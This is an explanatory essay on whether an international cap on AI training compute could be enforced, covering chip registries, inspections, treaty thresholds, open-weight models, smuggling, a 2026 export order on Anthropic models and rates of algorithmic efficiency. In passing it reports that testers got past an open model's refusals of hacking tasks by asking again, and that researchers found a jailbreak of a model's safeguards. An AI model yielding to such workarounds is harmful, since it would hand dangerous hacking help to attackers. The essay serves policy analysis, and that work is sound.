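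The draft treaty would give states 120 days to register every cluster above a set size, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Nuclear operators likewise record each transfer between material balance areas.

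Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. If a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 1,000, ships 600 and destroys 400 under supervision, it should end the year with exactly 20,000. If inspectors count 19,980, 20 chips are missing or somebody has falsified a record. In the earlier example, the 2 kilograms missing from the plutonium plant could have been measurement error.

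An owner could still report working chips as broken and keep them, so the draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. IAEA safeguards similarly continue until nuclear material has been used up or diluted so far that recovering it is no longer practical.

Inspectors could test a random sample of chips rather than every one. Belfield suggests such audits because a leading training run needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal their diversion. Suppose an owner of 20,000 chips has replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. An inspector who tests 90 chips at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, since 0.95^90 is about 0.01. But if the owner has replaced only 17, the inspector has to test about 4,700 chips for the same chance. Random audits therefore detect large diversions much more easily than small ones, and small diversions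 would matter more as a cap on compute fell.

The last step is to check what the chips are doing. The draft treaty lists inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare their computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

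Cameras and seals serve a similar purpose at nuclear sites, but if inspectors there lose continuity of knowledge, they can measure the uranium again to find out how far someone has enriched it. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a finished training run, so a gap in monitoring would be harder to repair.

Some of these methods are much closer to use than others. Ansari assessed 20 hardware controls and rated physical inspection as ready now and a chip registry as feasible in the near term. Tamper-proof counters inside the chip, which would record how many operations it had performed, still need research. He cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and cameras. Ansari thinks chips don't need to withstand every attack as long as an attack leaves evidence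 that inspectors can find, which is also how the IAEA's seals work.

### The draft agreement's thresholds

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training began. Smaller runs would need no permission.

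A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published weights. The treaty's members could not recall the published copies, but they could try to stop people from improving them much.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals owned that many. Scher and colleagues call running the chips at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic realistic but optimistic. At that speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second and would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The table applies the same assumptions to a data centre with 10,000 H100s.

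| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any training | 2 years | 28 hours |

The large data centre could break the main ban in little more than a day, whereas the IAEA's shortest usual detection goal is a month, so large sites would need continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that a government which expelled the inspectors might be able to move quickly. They rejected destroying the chips and closing the factories because they thought the world would lose too many benefits, although a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. A violator that exceeded 10^24 FLOP might also still need far more computation to build superintelligence.

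The 16-chip limit suits the ban only while the ban's threshold stays near 10^24. If the threshold fell to 10^22, an unregistered cluster could exceed it in about a week, so the chip limit would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit. But MIRI concedes in a post explaining the thresholds that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor even 16-chip clusters.

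The thresholds are far below the leading models of 2025, which MIRI did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model somewhat behind the leaders, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI chose such low thresholds mainly because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger run will improve a model's score at predicting text, but they can't tell from that score what the model will be able to do. They can test for dangerous abilities only after training, when it may be too late. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

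MIRI also wanted to account for improvements in algorithms, since it imagined the treaty taking effect a year or two later, when 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. And it thought the leading models might be only a couple of years from doing AI research on their own. If such models spread widely, the treaty's limits on research would be harder to enforce.

These are reasons for caution, but they do not justify choosing 10^24 FLOP in particular. MIRI calls the figure its best guess and admits it is gambling that nobody could build superintelligence with that much computation and pre-treaty methods. It also gave little weight to ease of enforcement, although it notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. The IAEA's significant quantities are also partly a matter of choice, but the physics of a nuclear explosion keeps them within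 a fairly narrow range. Negotiators setting a compute cap would have no such guide, and they could not easily prove a government wrong if it wanted a cap ten times higher.

They would also have to reconsider the thresholds each time algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower, so either could block a lasting reduction.

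### Radiation, existing chips and lawful uses

Chips emit no radiation, so border detectors cannot pick them up. Sastry and colleagues count this as a real limit of the analogy, since nuclear inspectors rely heavily on radiation to identify materials. The difference may matter less at borders than inside facilities, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and a smuggler can shield it with lead.

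Hendrycks and colleagues reply that chips, unlike uranium, are designed, so engineers can build in features that help control them. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from computers at known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Several such measurements could locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is precise enough to detect smuggling to a distant country but not a move across town.

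Unlike uranium, chips could also be made to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission to run. But Ansari says remote disabling still needs research and may be politically unrealistic, because countries that import chips would resent a foreign off-switch. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to add some of these features to existing chips through software updates, but an owner with something to hide could refuse to install them.

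Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without any such register. A million H100s could make up more than 58,000 clusters just over the 16-chip limit, while the IAEA applies safeguards at only about 1,300 sites. But most AI chips are in large data centres, which are easier to find. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for the rest using sales records, reporting laws and interviews with people who build data centres. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

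Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from old chips depends on how many are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total, so making many new chips would not reduce it. Belfield is less worried because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile. He is probably right about companies that want to stay in the lead, but obsolescence does much less to help enforce a compute cap. An old chip performs as many operations a second as it did when new, and a forbidden run needs fewer operations as algorithms improve. Chips eventually fail, while highly enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, but a hidden stock of chips could remain useful for years.

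Another objection is that AI chips have many lawful uses. Hatz found that critics of the nuclear analogy often contrast AI, which is useful throughout the economy, with nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology. Belfield replies that the controls would leave nearly all computing unaffected, citing an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

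Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using AI chips for permitted work, including running existing models. They see this as a reason for states to join, just as access to nuclear power is a reason to accept IAEA safeguards. The treaty's technical body could exempt applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars from the training limits.

Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster for training than for inference, so inspectors could restrict training by allowing only slow connections between chips. Telling the two apart is less clear-cut than measuring uranium enrichment, because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt a task many times and reinforcing what works, and the attempts are inference.

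Military data centres pose an even harder problem. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, although they worry that other states might find this unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the problem by leaving the military stocks of the five recognised nuclear powers outside safeguards. A treaty capping compute could not copy that exemption, because a state could do the forbidden training in one large uninspected military data centre.

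## The case that AI will spread as encryption did

Even if inspectors could account for every AI chip, a trained model is a file that anyone with access could copy. People who expect AI to spread like encryption think this matters more than the concentration of chipmaking, and some doubt that chipmaking will stay concentrated.

### Chips compared with uranium

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its product is "excludable", meaning that nobody else can get it without the members. They argue that plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition and that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that one company dominates each of chip design, manufacturing and lithography. But they think Chinese companies could eventually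 catch up because doing so would be so lucrative. The expertise to make slightly less advanced chips is already spreading, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware. Export controls also give everyone they cut off a reason to develop substitutes. On this view, the controls can delay the spread of a general-purpose technology but cannot stop it.

Part of this argument overstates how easily states could be denied nuclear material. Uranium ore is fairly common, although Horowitz and Kahn write that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. The main barrier was enrichment, and if Kemp is right, few states built a bomb even after that barrier had mostly gone. But a compute cap could rely less on states choosing to hold back.

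*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that dangerous uses are harder to separate from legitimate ones in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade or separating plutonium, so other states can sell it fuel and forbid those two steps. AI has no comparable step to forbid, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The separation is less clear in the nuclear case than the article suggests, because some submarines and research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Still, an inspector can measure uranium's enrichment level, whereas no measurement of a model's weights would reveal what its users intend.

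Klyman and Piliero also stress that many organisations build AI. In 2023, companies worldwide produced 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments produced two. A government that wanted to restrict AI would therefore have to restrict private companies, which have strong commercial reasons to look for loopholes.

Horowitz and Kahn add that nuclear weapons give a state most of their value at once. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. A state that cannot get the best model can use the second best, which may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. In that case, controlling a few leading companies would achieve little.

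How much this weakens the case for a compute cap depends on the cap's purpose. It is a strong objection to any plan to keep useful AI away from rivals or criminals. MIRI's draft treaty aims more narrowly to prevent superintelligence, and would let people keep using existing models. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make it all-or-nothing, as a bomb is, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The two sides therefore disagree about both whether there is a dangerous threshold and whether governments could stop anyone from crossing it.

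### Training a model and running one

Training a leading model takes thousands of times more hardware than running one copy of it. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They estimate that running the finished model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

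The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, and its training data came to roughly 30 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP, or some 90 billion times less.

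At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assumed, 10,000 H100s could do this training in about a week, while eight would need 23 years. But eight can run the finished model, because at four bits per parameter its weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in their combined memory. The weights also fit on a cheap portable disk. The largest training runs take far more computation. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels that figure speculative. That much computation would take 100,000 H100s about two months.

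Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

A company with millions of customers still needs many chips to serve them. A thief with eight chips could run only a few copies of a stolen model at once, so limits on hardware would restrict how widely anyone could use it. This restriction would matter a lot to a thief who hoped to automate an industry, but much less to one who wanted to break into a single company's network.

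### How quickly open models catch up

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model, and that users can remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got round this by asking again.

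Users can reach closed models only through the developer's own service. To measure how far open models trail behind them, researchers find when closed models first performed equally well.

| What researchers compared | Source and date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
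| Hacking tasks | AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking tasks | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and also had models attack simulated company networks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

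AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seemed to be closing. Epoch's general index does not show the same trend. AISI's result also does not mean that open models will quickly match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, another analysis of the gap, warns that the first model to pass a given score has often done so partly by luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, this luck makes the measured gap larger than the real one.

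The open models that trail by a few months are already useful to attackers. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. AISI found that one long attempt on a simulated network, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open. DeepSeek's model got less far, however.

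Other companies trained these open models rather than copying the closed models they match. They sometimes used distillation, in which a developer asks an existing model huge numbers of questions and trains a new one on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this with its models. The lag therefore mainly measures how fast competitors can repeat a result, and they still need chips to do so.

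If the United States alone stopped training larger models, others would probably catch up within about a year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. A cap that bound every country would stop the followers as well as the leaders. Epoch estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 were each trained with 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have prevented all eight, while a ban at 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would have allowed them.

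But no cap could withdraw models people had already downloaded. Judging by AISI's short tasks, a cap that took effect in June 2026 would have left everybody with access to models about as good at hacking as the best closed models of February. That level would rise with each month governments spent negotiating.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into the country as evidence that even tight controls can be evaded. Klyman and Piliero complain that Nvidia itself repeatedly circumvented the rules, but it did so openly, by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits. Regulators can close that gap by changing the limits, but smugglers would break the new limits too.

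Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had only incomplete public evidence, such as press reports about particular smugglers and deals.

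Court cases show more about how chips are smuggled than about how many are. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They also said workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently invented company. At about $31,000 a chip, the scheme involved roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024 alone. Either prosecutors had found only a small part of the trade, or the estimate was too high.

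Even the lowest estimate would be a serious leak under a compute cap, since anyone running 10,000 H100s in one data centre could break the draft treaty's main ban in little more than a day. But the smugglers were evading export controls that their customers' government had not agreed to and had no reason to enforce, and no international register recorded who held each chip. The smuggling record is therefore strong evidence that export controls leak, but weaker evidence about how many chips would escape a system of registration and inspection that both countries had accepted.

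### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has also tried to control access to finished models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable available to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

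At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

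Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the government's position. As Rozenshtein summarises it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

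Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the jailbroken model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including several of its own older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from using one product while a Chinese company offered another that could do the same task.

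The government soon retreated. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but that also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and more help testing them. But Axios noted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce, particularly about foreigners' access.

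The White House also used informal pressure. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners the government had approved, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the normal way to release models.

### The comparison with PGP

In a sponsored post, the training company QA compared the order with the American effort to contain PGP. It argued that the government had failed to control encryption because researchers publish mathematics and competitors can rebuild it independently, and suggested that controls on AI models might not last long either. QA has no special authority on the question, but the two cases have much in common. In both, officials applied export law to software with many ordinary uses, although foreigners could get something similar elsewhere. Fable was also a restricted version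 of a stronger product, as export-grade encryption was, and a jailbreak does to it roughly what the Fortify tool did to the export version of Netscape's browser.

Both cases also raised the question of what counts as an export. The Commerce Department can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule covers someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made this argument and claimed that the models are informational material, which some export laws protect. That claim resembles Bernstein's argument that source code is speech. The government lifted the order a week after the suit, so the dispute ended before the courts settled either question.

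But Fable's weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled, so one letter was enough to end public access worldwide in an evening. Nobody could switch PGP off, because copies were on users' own computers, where American investigators could not reach them. QA acknowledges this difference. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have been almost useless.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials have a physical chokepoint, with serial numbers to record and sites to visit. It points out that users can hide their location with commercial software, and that an American could forward a model's answers to a foreigner. These are good reasons to doubt that the Commerce Department could have blocked foreigners without also blocking Americans. They are weaker objections to shutting off a model completely, because the servers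 that run a closed model are a physical chokepoint. The shutdown worked, but it cut off Americans as well, and the government gave it up after 18 days.

### Why new training runs are different

R Street's own test favours controls on chips, because chips have serial numbers and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. Klyman and Piliero also accept the distinction between chips and models, which had no equivalent in encryption, although they think the nuclear analogy misses more than it captures. They write that governments can control compute because few countries make the chips needed to train advanced models, but that stopping a finished model from spreading is nearly impossible.

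| | Making the first one | Making another |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Needs fissile material | Needs more fissile material |
| Encryption program | Needs an ordinary computer | Costs almost nothing |
| Leading AI model | Needs thousands of specialised chips | Costs almost nothing |

If American officials had deleted every copy of the encryption program PGP, a competent programmer could have written a replacement on a home computer, whereas replacing a leading AI model would require a large data centre. The encryption precedent is therefore a good guide to what happens once a developer publishes a model, but not to whether anyone can train the next one.

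A compute cap would have to stop a forbidden training run before it finished. It would have less room for error than nuclear safeguards, because people everywhere might be able to copy a model that inspectors missed, while a missed diversion of nuclear material might mean one more bomb. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a forbidden run and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one group succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

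A government or company that had secretly broken the cap might keep the weights to itself, because publishing them would reveal the violation and give competitors the result for free. A group that wanted to defeat the cap on principle would not have these reasons for secrecy. Zimmermann, for example, gave PGP away when he could have sold it.

The distinction between chips and weights also depends on training remaining expensive. If better algorithms and faster chips eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, making such a model would be about as easy as writing an encryption program was in 1991, and controlling chips would no longer help.

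## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Bomb designs spread, but building a bomb still required fissile material. In AI, the spread of know-how reduces the physical requirement, because developers who learn a better training method can reach the same capability with less compute and therefore fewer chips.

The closest nuclear parallel to falling compute requirements is the gas centrifuge that Kemp describes, which made weapon-grade uranium much cheaper but did not reduce the amount a bomb needs. How long inspectors could enforce a falling compute cap depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

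### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. At a rate of 3x, developers a year from now can match today's capability with a third of the training compute.

To estimate the rate, researchers need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its capability. Companies often keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to compare over long periods because models soon get nearly full marks on most benchmarks, or standard tests.

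Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided the second problem by using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They started from a known formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then increased the effective values of N and D each year, as if a newer model were larger and had seen more data than it really had. They fitted this equation to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

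The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. The post calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3x estimate runs from 1.5x to 64x.

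### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict the actual scores. Two AI models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

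The next step was to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. The researchers assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

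This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply rates of 5x and 4x, but the third implies 20x, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their range, which also allows for statistical error, is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

A few weeks later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, reported much faster rates for 2023 to 2025. Scher picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks, found each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. He repeated this for other scores. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60x.

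Scher checked this against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But Scher's rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x, and a critic in the comments argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. The critic added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The critic still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold over the following year, compared with Scher's estimate of twentyfold.

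Researchers in 2026 have not narrowed the range much. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the yearly fall at 2x to 6x, relying on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cited estimates from 3x to 60x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x.

The newest estimate, from October, is a rate of about 2.5x, which Tadepalli (2026) got by pooling four earlier figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He mainly wanted to know how fast the compute needed to run a model falls, so his figure is only indirect evidence about training.

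| Source | What it measures | Yearly rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, leading models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around Scher's own best guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI | The newsletter author's judgement, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
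| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers know that the capability is possible, and they can often use distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, which is not available to someone trying to build the most capable system yet. Scher's rate therefore probably overstates how quickly the compute needed to build such a system falls.

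### From 10,000 chips to 16

Suppose a training run takes 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. At the chip speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, this is about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. If run length and chip speed stay the same, 16 H100s will be enough once the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 10,000 / 16 = 625. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, that takes ln(625) / ln(r) years.

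| Yearly rate | The cap has to halve every | 16 H100s are enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 5.9 years |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 3.6 years |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 2.8 years |
| 16x | 3.0 months | 2.3 years |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 1.6 years |

By then, regulators would have had to lower the cap to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the run illegal. Existing rules are not designed to change this fast. The EU can revise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically. He also cites researchers who want to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

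Starting with a lower cap would delay the date when developers could reach a given capability without exceeding the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which limit training compute. The lowest limit is MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and the highest is 10^27. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, that thousandfold difference amounts to a delay of 6.3 years. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, the delay is only 2.5 years.

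Which row of the table applies depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. Companies have already trained models with more compute than the run in this example, so anyone repeating it would be catching up, and the faster rates are more relevant. MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, which nobody has built. Suppose training one would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a number chosen only for illustration. Sixteen H100s running for 100 days could train it after 10.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after 6.3 years if it falls by a factor of 6.

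A violator who ran the 16 chips for two years instead of 100 days would get 7.3 times as much computation, and so could start 1.8 years sooner if the compute needed falls 3x a year, or six months sooner if it falls 60x a year. Developers can also make up for less training by letting a finished model do more work on each problem, for example by trying many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that this might cut the training needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, a factor of 100, but presents this as a possibility, not a measurement. The violator would then need more chips, or more time, whenever they used the model.

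Limited memory might delay a violator. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and conventional training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so they could hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. Training a larger model would require slower methods that keep some of the data outside the chips' memory. This limit matters less if better methods also reduce the model size needed for a given capability, as they often have.

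The calculation also assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, but the cap itself might slow it down.

### Would a cap slow progress?

Some of the gains in efficiency may have come from making training runs bigger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without certain innovations to measure how much compute each saved. Most of the innovations saved about the same proportion at every scale tested, and together the tested innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. From other studies, the researchers estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. The total reduction was therefore less than a factor of 100, compared with an estimate of about 22,000 from historical data for 2012 to 2023.

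Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the gap. They compared the transformer, the design today's language models use, with the LSTM, the leading design before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew as the training runs got larger.

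The researchers extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023. Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to the transformer and a correction, published in 2022, to how developers balance model size against training data.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress in methods came from developers getting more out of a few old discoveries as they used more compute. A cap would end that part of the progress by stopping training runs from growing. New methods would also save less compute at the smaller scales the cap still allowed.

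The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI says the researchers extrapolated their results to runs about 100,000 times larger than any they had done. They also relied on published estimates for the effect of better data and did not cover post-training, the refinement after pretraining. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says researchers still need efficiency estimates at several scales to determine how much scale matters.

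A cap could also slow progress by depriving researchers of compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total computation and amount of hardware its inventors used in their published experiments. He then counted how many would have been possible under various caps.

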